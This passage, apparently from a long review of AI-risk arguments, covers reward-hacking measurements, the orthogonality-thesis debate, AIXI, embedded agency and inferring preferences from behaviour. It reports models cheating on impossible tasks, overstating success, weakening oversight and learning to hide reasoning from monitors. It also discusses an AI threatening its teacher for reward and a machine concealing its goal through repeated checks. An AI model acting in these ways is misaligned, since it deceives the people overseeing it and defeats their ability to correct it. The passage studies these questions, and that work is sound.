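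This is evidence against inferring a lasting hidden goal from current reward hacking, though ordinary tests would have trouble finding such a goal. A test without an answer key, for example, can't show what a model would do to get one. The same researchers say that normal behavioural evaluations would barely have revealed that Hacker-Opus was misaligned, even though they had built it to be. Anthropic has also written that reliably finding the most worrying behaviour before a model's release "remains challenging".

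Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. A report by the software company Cursor found more reward hacking in more capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating in more capable models overall, but less in the newer Claude models than in an older one. On a benchmark called SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup.

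Task difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement. A model that can solve a problem honestly has little need to cheat on it, so its cheating rate on a fixed set of problems may fall because the problems have become easy for it. Thaman found that models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat again on harder versions. Impossible tasks avoid this ambiguity because a model can pass them only by cheating.

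*Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model), includes results of this kind:

| Impossible tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer screen, neutral instructions | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer screen, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

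Mythos Preview did better in every row, and a warning had more effect on it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if greater ability inevitably brought greater disregard. The digest also reports that the model showed "no sign of unexpected coherent goals". But it hacked one coding task in five after being directly told not to, and it sometimes got around explicit constraints by reading their wording very narrowly, much as Hibbard's imaginary lawyer looked for loopholes in Asimov's laws.

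Later models haven't continued to improve steadily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour in its automated audit. These results don't support a steady trend in either direction. Anthropic is also assessing its own products and has some incentive to be generous, although it evidently does publish unfavourable results. It expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance, but that is a forecast about effort and could come true even if the rate of cheating falls.

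### How often models do what people mean

The experiments so far deliberately tempted models. In everyday use, people ask for things that are possible, and the models usually try to provide them. Even on impossible problems, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time when the problems were short and the instructions strict. The research organisation Transluce examined records of real coding sessions, and according to Rogero, nearly 2% contained severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight. Milder cases were common. At that rate, a tool that many people use every day produces a lot of severe incidents, but it is still far from routinely giving people something they would hate.

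Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents should make catastrophe less likely. These are programs that call a language model repeatedly to make plans and carry them out, and that keep their goals and beliefs as ordinary sentences. The designer can write the agent's goal in English, without needing a reward function that might leave something out or training examples that might suggest the wrong goal, as in CoinRun. People can also read the agent's plans. An agent told to cheer up the residents of a nursing home would interpret the request using everything the language model has learned about old people and loneliness, and if it planned to sedate them, anyone could read that plan in its files.

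This is a very strong answer to misreading, and the systems that companies have built since then support it. It is a weaker answer to disregard, because it assumes that the sentence in the file drives the behaviour. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests, so the component that was supposed to make a reward function unnecessary is itself trained with one. Thaman associates this training with higher rates of reward hacking. The agent's file may contain the instruction "fix the bug", while the model that reads it was rewarded during much of its training for making tests pass.

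Readable plans help monitors catch cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that other language models, set to watch for cheating, caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems and 42% to 65% on large projects. But Rogero reports that when trainers used this kind of monitor to penalise models for suspicious reasoning, the models could learn to hide the reasoning and keep cheating.

Developers also say they want models to follow intentions, which matters because some versions of the happiness story rely on builders who aim at something cruder. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, describes changes to the company's public account of how its models should behave. It says models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand human intentions and values, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions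 don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". A new part of the Model Spec explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

This standard demands more than literal obedience, although the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The hard cases matter most here because in them a model has to give up something, such as a passing grade, to do what the user meant.

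OpenAI doesn't claim to have achieved the aim stated in the Spec. According to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) that relays a Reuters report, the company's models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and it is exploring new ways to train the principles into them. A model can learn what the Spec requires by reading it, but whether it acts accordingly also depends on what its other training rewarded. A coding task that rewards any passing test, for example, rewards something other than following the Spec.

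## Can a general intelligence never question its goal?

The paperclip machine out-thinks all of humanity and yet never gives up paperclips as a waste of effort. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argued that this combination looks possible only because people use the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstructed the standard case for AI risk like this:

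1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could bring about human extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control needs a much stronger form of general intelligence, the broad ability that people have. The premise about goals needs only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. It is true of that kind of intelligence because a search for good plans can serve any end. But if the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

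Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, they argue, the premise about goals holds only for the instrumental part, and the rest of a superintelligence's intelligence might still limit its goals.

They then tried using each sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If both concern general intelligence, the premise about goals becomes doubtful. People sometimes examine a goal, decide it is a poor one and drop it, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could do the same. A machine that exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to as well. The premise about control becomes doubtful if both concern instrumental intelligence, because a purely instrumental machine might never look beyond its task.

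### Looking beyond the board

Müller and Cannon use the word "frame" for the range of things an agent treats as relevant to what it is doing. A chess program has a very narrow frame. It may beat every human player, but it has no information about what the pieces look like or its own need for electricity, so its skill is no danger to anyone. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it also treats its power supply and its opponents' psychology as relevant.

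In their view, a machine that can widen its frame like this has more than instrumental intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it and let the child win, or may stop playing because something more important has come up. If the robot can step back far enough to think about the power supply, why couldn't it also ask whether winning matters?

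To illustrate this, they imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program. They list fourteen thoughts it might have. The standard argument needs the machine to have four of them, and supposedly puts the other ten out of its reach. Some examples:

| Thoughts the machine can supposedly have | Thoughts it supposedly cannot have |
|---|---|
| A bribe would make my opponent lose, so I will rob a bank | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
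| I can't win if someone switches me off | I am responsible for what I do |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances | Dominating the world might cause suffering and violate people's rights |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Some things matter more than my winning at Go |

They consider the line between the two columns arbitrary. They argue that a machine able to realise so much about the world should also realise that its goal is open to question.

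But another of their illustrations shows a gap in this reasoning. They compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes and may give up one battle to win the war. The general moves between many frames, but she wants to win the war in all of them. Whether her side deserves to win is a different kind of question, and even a brilliant general may never ask it. Likewise, a chess robot can think about its power supply as a new means of winning without doubting that winning is worthwhile.

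### Two ways to rescue the argument

Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might repair the argument, one of which is relativism about goals. If no goal is better than any other, a machine that reflects on its goal will find nothing to correct, however general its intelligence. They object that anyone who assumes this can call human extinction bad only by their own ethics, and cannot discuss the matter with someone whose ethics favours it. They add that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption.

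Häggström called this a straw man. He is very sceptical about objective moral truths, yet he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. Two parents who both want their children to be safe can usefully argue about speed limits without settling whether that wish is objectively correct. The argument also doesn't need relativism. Even if some goals really are better than others, a machine will keep a bad one if learning that it is bad doesn't motivate it to change.

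The other repair assumes that the machine has the moral insight that its goal is wrong but no motivation to change it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is possible. Kant held that more rational beings would be better motivated to act morally, while Hume held that a belief cannot motivate anyone without a desire. Müller and Cannon ask whether moral insight can exist without moral motivation, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and whether such a machine would be dangerous. Only the first question bears on this repair, because the machine would still be strongly motivated to make paperclips, just as a tax cheat who lacks the motive to pay what he owes still has plenty of other motives.

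They also think that this repair would make the premise about goals unnecessary. But the repair is close to what the premise's defenders mean by it. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips could reason about ethics better than any philosopher and still not be motivated to act on its conclusions.

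### Häggström's four possibilities

Müller and Cannon reasoned that a superintelligence would keep a bad goal only if it couldn't reflect on goals, could but never did, reflected on them but never revised them, or revised them but didn't act on the result. They rejected all four possibilities because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström considered the same four and came to a different conclusion.

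He agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since people can. He also agreed that it would act on any goal it adopted, because in AI a system's goal is what it acts to achieve. He was less sure how often it would reflect on its final goal rather than its instrumental ones. People seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do it even more, but he called this a wild extrapolation and thought the answer might depend on the machine's design.

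His main argument extends Omohundro's point about goal protection to a machine that does reflect on its goal. Suppose the paperclip machine asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two by how many paperclips each would lead to. If keeping its goal would lead to a trillion paperclips and switching would lead to a million, it keeps its goal, which is the correct answer by its own standard.

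A paperclip-maximizing machine would change its goal if doing so led to more paperclips. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the machine and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The machine agrees and rewrites its goal for the sake of the paperclips.

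Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing in this way. For example, a student who stops wanting to be a concert pianist isn't irrational for practising less.

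This is a good objection to calling a change of goal irrational, but it is weaker against Häggström's prediction. His machine decides before the change, while its goal is still to make paperclips. If it chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips, it will reject the change, whether or not rationality requires this. Freedom to change its goal also doesn't give the machine a reason to choose a more humane one. In a reply to critics, Southan agreed that a pure egoist might want to remain one even if there are objective moral truths.

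The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond its narrow interest in paperclips and judge goals by some more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that if a machine did this, making paperclips was never its final goal, and that its real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

He later admitted that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he was defending. This is a real weakness, because defining a final goal as one that reflection on better goals would never change doesn't show that any general intelligence has such a goal.

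### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström answers the table of thoughts by distinguishing two ways a thought can be accessible. A machine may be able only to consider a proposition, or it may also be able to conclude that the proposition is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, including the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility. But intelligence also involves rejecting falsehoods. Anyone can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, and greater intelligence makes a person less likely to believe it. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone does not have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, and the Go machine would be right to reject the proposition that it does.

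This isn't convincing by itself, because a superintelligence would know that people who call killing bad aren't talking about Go. But Häggström also considers versions of the claim that don't depend on the machine's goal, such as that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or that it would leave the world with less pleasure relative to suffering. The machine can accept both and keep killing, because its goal is to win at Go. On this answer, we don't need to separate thoughts the machine can have from thoughts it can't. It can understand all fourteen and believe any that are true, though not all of them will affect what it does.

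### If there are moral facts

Häggström conceded that most of his reasoning would fail if three controversial views were all true in a strong enough form. The first, moral realism, is that there are objective moral truths. The second, which he calls moral cognitivism, is that the machine could discover them. The third, a strong form of moral internalism, is that knowing them would compel the machine to act on them. He named this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If all three views held, the paperclip machine would probably abandon paperclips for whatever morality required.

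That might not save anyone. If morality requires as much pleasure as possible, the machine would have a strong moral reason to convert all matter, including people, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom considered this case in his 2014 book and suggested a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and almost all the rest of the accessible universe would be used to maximize pleasure.

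Each view in the Tall Order is fairly popular on its own. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Moral internalism had 41% support, and the opposite view, externalism, had 45%. If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% of specialists would hold both views (0.65 × 0.41). The true figure is probably lower, since Dung notes that realists are more likely to be externalists. A survey can't establish which views are correct, but this one shows that most specialists don't accept both.

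Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't help even if it were true. Internalists say that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation not to do it. This is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction of what learning about ethics will do to an agent. An internalist can accept that a professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but will say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements. Internalists would say the same of a machine that says "killing is wrong" while turning people into paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting".

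Many internalists hold a weaker view still, for example that moral judgements motivate only psychologically normal people, or that other motives can outweigh moral ones. To rule out the paperclip machine, moral understanding would have to produce a motivation strong enough to override the machine's existing goal, which is more than internalists usually claim.

Some recent work gives more reason for hope. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if moral realism is true, a future AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also says that people deserve praise and blame only because they can break moral rules. An AI that was a moral agent in this sense could break them too. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) attributes to Pearce the view that an agent that can examine its own pain and pleasure will discover from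 them what is good and bad. This would apply only to machines with feelings, and an agent that hates its own pain may still not care about the pain of others.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) points out that an AI could commit itself to acting on its moral judgements even if externalists are right that such judgements have no motivating force of their own. But intelligence alone doesn't supply that commitment, so it has to come from something else, such as training.

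### Does the charge of equivocation stand?

The charge of inconsistency holds against anyone who shows that a narrow planner can have any goal and then assumes the same of a superintelligence. It doesn't hold against a more careful argument that uses "intelligence" throughout to mean the ability to work out what is true and what would achieve a goal, in nearly every domain, including ethics and the machine's own motives. A machine with enough of this ability can reason outside any frame it is given, so it could escape human control. It could also have a terrible goal, as long as its conclusions about ethics don't have to change what it wants.

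That last condition may be false. If so, the argument has a false premise, which is a different fault from using one word in two senses. Müller and Cannon were right that somebody has to defend the condition. Häggström and Dung have given good reasons to think it could hold, but haven't shown that it would hold for the machines people are likely to build.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "intelligence" to mean pursuing a goal and "wisdom" to mean asking whether the goal deserves to be pursued. This makes the orthogonality thesis true almost by definition, but it doesn't show that a real machine could have one ability without the other. One of the paper's arguments for separating the two also relies on the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim in dispute.

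### Possible minds and likely minds

The orthogonality thesis has a weak reading, that a superintelligence with a terrible goal is possible, and a strong reading, that such machines are likely. Some people go further and assume that a machine's intelligence is no evidence of what its goals are. Something can be possible without being likely. Muggsy Bogues played fourteen seasons in the NBA at 1.60 metres tall, yet anyone who knows only that a man plays in the NBA should still bet that he is tall.

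Most of Bostrom's arguments support only the weak reading, though the name "orthogonality thesis" suggests the strong one because "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated". He also expected a machine with a simple goal, like making paperclips, to be easier to build than one with human values, so he didn't treat all goals as equally likely.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the weak version: training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This is enough to rebut the claim that a superintelligence is bound to be good, but it doesn't establish how worried we should be. Even a machine that could have any goal might not do the alarming things that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) grants that there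 may be no limits on an AI's goals, but points out that the instrumental convergence thesis still needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal.

Häggström argued that since nobody can be certain of the Tall Order, the risk of catastrophe is above zero. That is correct, but a risk above zero can be minute. He said he didn't mean a tiny risk, and put the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%. That figure depends on reasons he gave in a book, not on the possibility of a paperclip machine.

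There is some evidence that intelligence and decent goals go together. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, although the physicist Werner Heisenberg was a striking exception. But these people all had human instincts and upbringings, so they are a poor guide to a machine that has neither.

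The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung also discusses, suggests more generally that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to other people's interests may have a common root, so that removing one would seriously damage the other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, bad superintelligences would be possible but unusual.

Dung's evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning, where the same methods can train a system to pursue almost any reward, including a meaningless one. He thinks the reward fixes the system's final goal in a loose sense. That is doubtful, because some agents, like the one in CoinRun, learned something other than what their trainers rewarded. Such cases don't suggest, however, that becoming more skilled gives a system good goals. He leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce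 the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs. If it couldn't, the need for those abilities would restrict the machine's goals.

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, suggested to Häggström that a machine revising its goal might eventually settle on one of several stable goals. The orthogonality thesis suggests that there are very many of these, and the Tall Order suggests only one. If the number is somewhere in between, builders would need to find out which stable goals are good for people and start the machine close to one of them. They might also accidentally push the machine away from that goal. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* warns that an AI able to reflect on its goals could have reasons to reject them if people control it too coercively.

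### One goal or many

Häggström's machine judges every proposal by a single goal. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no general intelligence could work this way. Living things have many separate mechanisms that favour some actions and block others, rather than one overall score. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. These mechanisms also direct attention to what matters, which an intelligent agent needs because no computer could examine every possibility. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, ways for a chess game to go, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms.

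Heylighen concludes that intelligence can't be separated from values, because an agent needs values to decide which possibilities to consider. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have to consider every obstacle to making them, from hurricanes to nesting birds, and then how the remedies might interfere with one another, so it would never finish.

These numbers show that a machine can't find the best plan by checking every possibility, but a machine with one goal might still find very good plans. AlphaGo's only goal was to win at Go, which has far more possible positions than chess, and it learned which moves were worth examining. Its goal determined what was relevant. Heylighen's doubt is more reasonable for a machine acting in the open world, since Go has fixed rules and a small board. Even there, though, a paperclip machine wouldn't need a complete list of obstacles, just as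 a paperclip company doesn't need one.

He also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn facts and values together from human writing. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would look up materials and machinery, and Heylighen puts the probability that it would suggest using human flesh at zero. This is a good reason to expect language models to have more humane aims than a mind chosen at random. But he is too confident in putting the probability at zero, because developers then train these models with rewards. Hacker-Opus had also learned from human writing, and reward training still led it to attack systems that researchers had put off limits.

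The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026) goes further than Heylighen and argues that rational people don't have final goals at all. Its main example is a mathematician who advances mathematics by doing it well. Her good work leads to more good work and improves her sense of what good work is, so she can't neatly separate means from ends. An AI that did mathematics this way might not see taking over the planet for more computing power as part of mathematics, although the essay calls the issue "nuanced". It also accepts that single-minded optimisers may well be a natural kind of agent. The essay therefore describes a safer kind of machine that builders could aim for, but doesn't rule out the paperclip machine.

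Having several values would help explain how people question their goals. Someone who gives up counting sand probably does so because she also cares about her friends, her health or being useful, and the counting gets in the way. She doesn't need a standard independent of everything she cares about. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. On either account, a machine with many values could use some of them to criticise another. A machine that cared about paperclips, mathematics and tidy warehouses might well decide that it had been making too many paperclips, but those values would give it no reason to spare people living where it wanted to build a warehouse.

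## What perfect knowledge of the world would supply

Both sides of the dispute often assume the machine has near-perfect knowledge. Defenders use this assumption to explain why nobody could stop the machine, and critics use it to argue that such a machine couldn't mistake what people want. But "knowledge of the world" can mean predicting physical events, predicting what people will do, or knowing what they value. A casino may predict to the minute how long a regular customer will stay at the slot machines. That prediction can be right whether he is enjoying himself or wishing he could stop. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes a model built to predict people from one built to find out what they want.

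### An exact version of the ideal

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has given the idea of a perfect learner and planner a precise mathematical form, which he calls AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as an agent that takes turns with its environment. In round *k* the agent takes an action *a*<sub>k</sub>, and the environment returns an observation *o*<sub>k</sub>, such as a camera image, and a reward *r*<sub>k</sub>, which is a number. The agent lives for *m* rounds and chooses each action by this rule:

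*a*<sub>k</sub> = arg max<sub>a<sub>k</sub></sub> ∑<sub>o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub></sub> … max<sub>a<sub>m</sub></sub> ∑<sub>o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub></sub> [*r*<sub>k</sub> + … + *r*<sub>m</sub>] ∑<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be producing everything the agent observes. The last sum includes only the programs that would produce exactly this sequence of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. A program ℓ(*q*) bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. The square bracket is the sum of the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima cover every possible future, averaging over what the environment might do and taking the best action at each turn.

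Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has observed so far, one 100 bits long and the other 110. The shorter one has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times the weight. If it predicts a reward for pressing the left button and the longer one predicts a reward for pressing the right, AIXI presses the left button. If no reward comes, the shorter program no longer fits and AIXI relies on the longer one.

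AIXI starts with no knowledge of physics, language or people. Hutter argues that it could still learn any learnable task, and reports a proof that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Simplified versions of AIXI have learned Pac-Man and a small form of poker without being given the rules.

Nothing in AIXI's formula refers to what anyone wants. Some of the programs may contain very good models of human beings, but people matter to AIXI's choices only as far as they affect its rewards. Among the things a robot with an AIXI brain might do, Hutter lists threatening its teacher to get more reward.

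### Why nobody can build it

To apply the rule, AIXI would have to determine which programs fit its history. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. So no computer, however fast, can calculate AIXI's choices exactly.

Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI was at least "limit-computable", meaning that a program could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody could tell when it had. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that it isn't. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, which is very hard to establish. A version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit-computable.

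Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI would still treat itself as separate from the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but can't be changed by anything that happens in the game. Real machines can be changed by the world they act in, since their chips can overheat and people can edit their software.

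Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why it is hard for an agent to model a world that it is part of. The agent is smaller than the world, and a model of every detail would have to include the agent and its model. They allow that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and how the universe began, but it could work out the consequences only roughly. Its predictions can also change what it is predicting. They imagine a mapmaker drawing the route of an unfinished road for builders who will read the map and then build the road somewhere else, so that no map can be right.

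A second AIXI causes similar trouble. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's guarantees assume the true environment is among the programs it considers. AIXI isn't computable, so an environment containing another AIXI isn't among those programs. Researchers have partly repaired this with "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about machines that use the same device, and give random answers where a definite one would create a paradox. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but it still requires unlimited computation.

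They also examined a simpler repair, in which the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. They proved that this agent can fail to learn an environment whose only rule is that each reward copies the action just taken. The proof uses a specially chosen sequence of actions that the agent might never produce. Changing how the agent calculates probabilities solves the problem in environments without randomness.

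AIXI can learn that certain events tend to precede low rewards, but it cannot represent someone changing the rule by which it chooses. Omohundro's argument for self-protection is about a machine that knows it is an object people can switch off or alter. AIXI, the best-known exact model of a perfect predictor, therefore lacks some of the self-knowledge that the coffee story requires.

### Perfection or a large advantage

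None of the three main scenarios requires perfect knowledge of the world. The coffee robot only has to foresee that someone may try to switch it off. The machines in the other two scenarios have to plan better than people, as a chess grandmaster plans better than a beginner without foreseeing every possible game.

An AI can be dangerous even if it is worse than people in important ways. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* describes an AI that understands much of the world less well than people do, cannot develop new scientific theories and cannot keep itself running for more than a year, yet suddenly releases an organism that kills everyone. The paper also considers an AI that imitates people shallowly but is dangerous because of its speed and scale.

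A scenario needs something closer to the ideal if its machine must never make a mistake. Suppose a machine is hiding its goal and has an independent 0.999 chance of getting through each check. Its chance of getting through ten checks is about 0.99, but for a thousand checks it falls to about 0.37. A large advantage over its overseers is therefore enough for a short deception but not for a long one under constant testing, which requires near-perfection. A story in which two such machines predict each other perfectly may not be coherent. If both are playing rock-paper-scissors to win, for example, each would change its move to beat the other's predicted move.

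Even perfect prediction of people's behaviour wouldn't necessarily stop a machine from harming them by accident. Some critics, who also rely on the ideal of perfect knowledge, argue that it would, because a machine that could predict people perfectly would have to know what they want.

### Tea, coffee and three explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that a machine knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They divide the person into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes all of the person's rationality and biases. The machine has to work out the reward function from the behaviour.

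Suppose Ines always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of tea to Ines | Value of coffee to Ines | How she chooses | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values most | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values least | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever the values are | Either |

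Offering her a drink every day for fifty years wouldn't help, because each explanation predicts that she would choose tea every time. Asking her wouldn't help either if the machine treats her answer as one more piece of behaviour. An anti-rational Ines who valued coffee would say she loved tea, and would complain if the machine brought her coffee.

The problem extends beyond these three. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So without assumptions about Ines's planner, her behaviour can't rule out any reward function, even one that values her house burning down above everything else. A machine acting on her behalf can't guarantee a small shortfall by being cautious. Whatever it does, she might have a reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

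When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The anti-rational explanation is the rational one with two minus signs added, so the two programs have nearly the same length. The indifferent one is a program that reproduces her behaviour, plus a reward of zero. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, and these three contain hardly anything else, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

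A realistic account of Ines would probably be longer, because it would have to separate her tastes from her mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much people would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats this effect as a bias has to include its size for each product and each person. A rule that favours short programs would tend to reject that detail.

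This last step is a conjecture. Human behaviour comes from brains that presumably contain something like tastes and habits, so the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour might also contain the realistic account. But reversing both signs in that account would give another in which Ines wants the opposite of everything she seems to want. The two accounts would be almost the same length, so simplicity would be no basis for choosing between them.

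Perfect knowledge of the world would include a person's brain as well as her behaviour, which could help a machine infer what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to match his bet. She may want his money and think that her cards are better. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that his cards are better. Her reward functions in these two cases are exact opposites, but her reasoning also differs, because she relies on her cards in the first case and on Bob's manner in the second. A machine that could follow her reasoning could tell the two cases apart, provided it knew which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob. Identifying those parts would again require interpretation.

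### What people add to what they see

Nobody watching Ines seriously considers the anti-rational explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that people mostly choose what they like. Observation alone can't justify these assumptions, but anyone who makes them can learn a lot about a person's preferences from their behaviour.

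*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar mathematical result for someone who is still learning what to do and whose average regret shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can learn only which action that person prefers in each situation. With stronger assumptions about how the learner chooses, the observer can also estimate the rewards and put a limit on the error.

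Human writing is full of the assumptions a machine would need. *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a shorter version of Armstrong and Mindermann's case, suggests that a machine that understands human concepts might need only a collection of psychology research and an instruction to take it as roughly true. One commenter on the post concedes that this wouldn't produce exactly the right assumptions, but expects it to come much closer than other approaches.

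Research with language models gives some support to this idea. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes influenced the choice, not that Brown comes first in the alphabet. A standard statistical model of preferences treats all such differences as equally plausible reasons. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model suggest reasons for choices and condense them into a short list of considerations, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. In tests with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, a preference model limited to these considerations predicted new choices better than one limited to random features. Letting people correct the model's inferences about them could improve its predictions further.

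All three explanations of Ines predict equally well, so better predictions alone couldn't show that the model had found what people value. Participants preferred the profiles that Wojtowicz and colleagues' method produced, and this more relevant result is evidence that language models have learned to interpret choices much as people do.

The theorem shows that a machine could, without contradiction, predict everyone's behaviour and still be wrong about what they value. But it supports the happiness story less than it first seems to, because a machine that has learned from human writing would also have learned how people interpret protests. If it ignored them, it would do so despite understanding what they meant.

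### When the world model changes

A goal also has to refer to something in the machine's world model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for cases where the model changes and the old goal no longer clearly applies. An ontology here is the set of things that exist according to the model. In de Blanc's example, a machine that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The machine must then decide what its goal means before it can plan.

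In De Blanc's worked example, a machine's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it models as four places in a row. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's method translates each place in the new model into one or more places in the old one, and scores it by the old goal. A program searches for the translation that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions.

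| Place in the new corridor | Translation into the old corridor |
|---|---|
| First | First |
| Second | Second |
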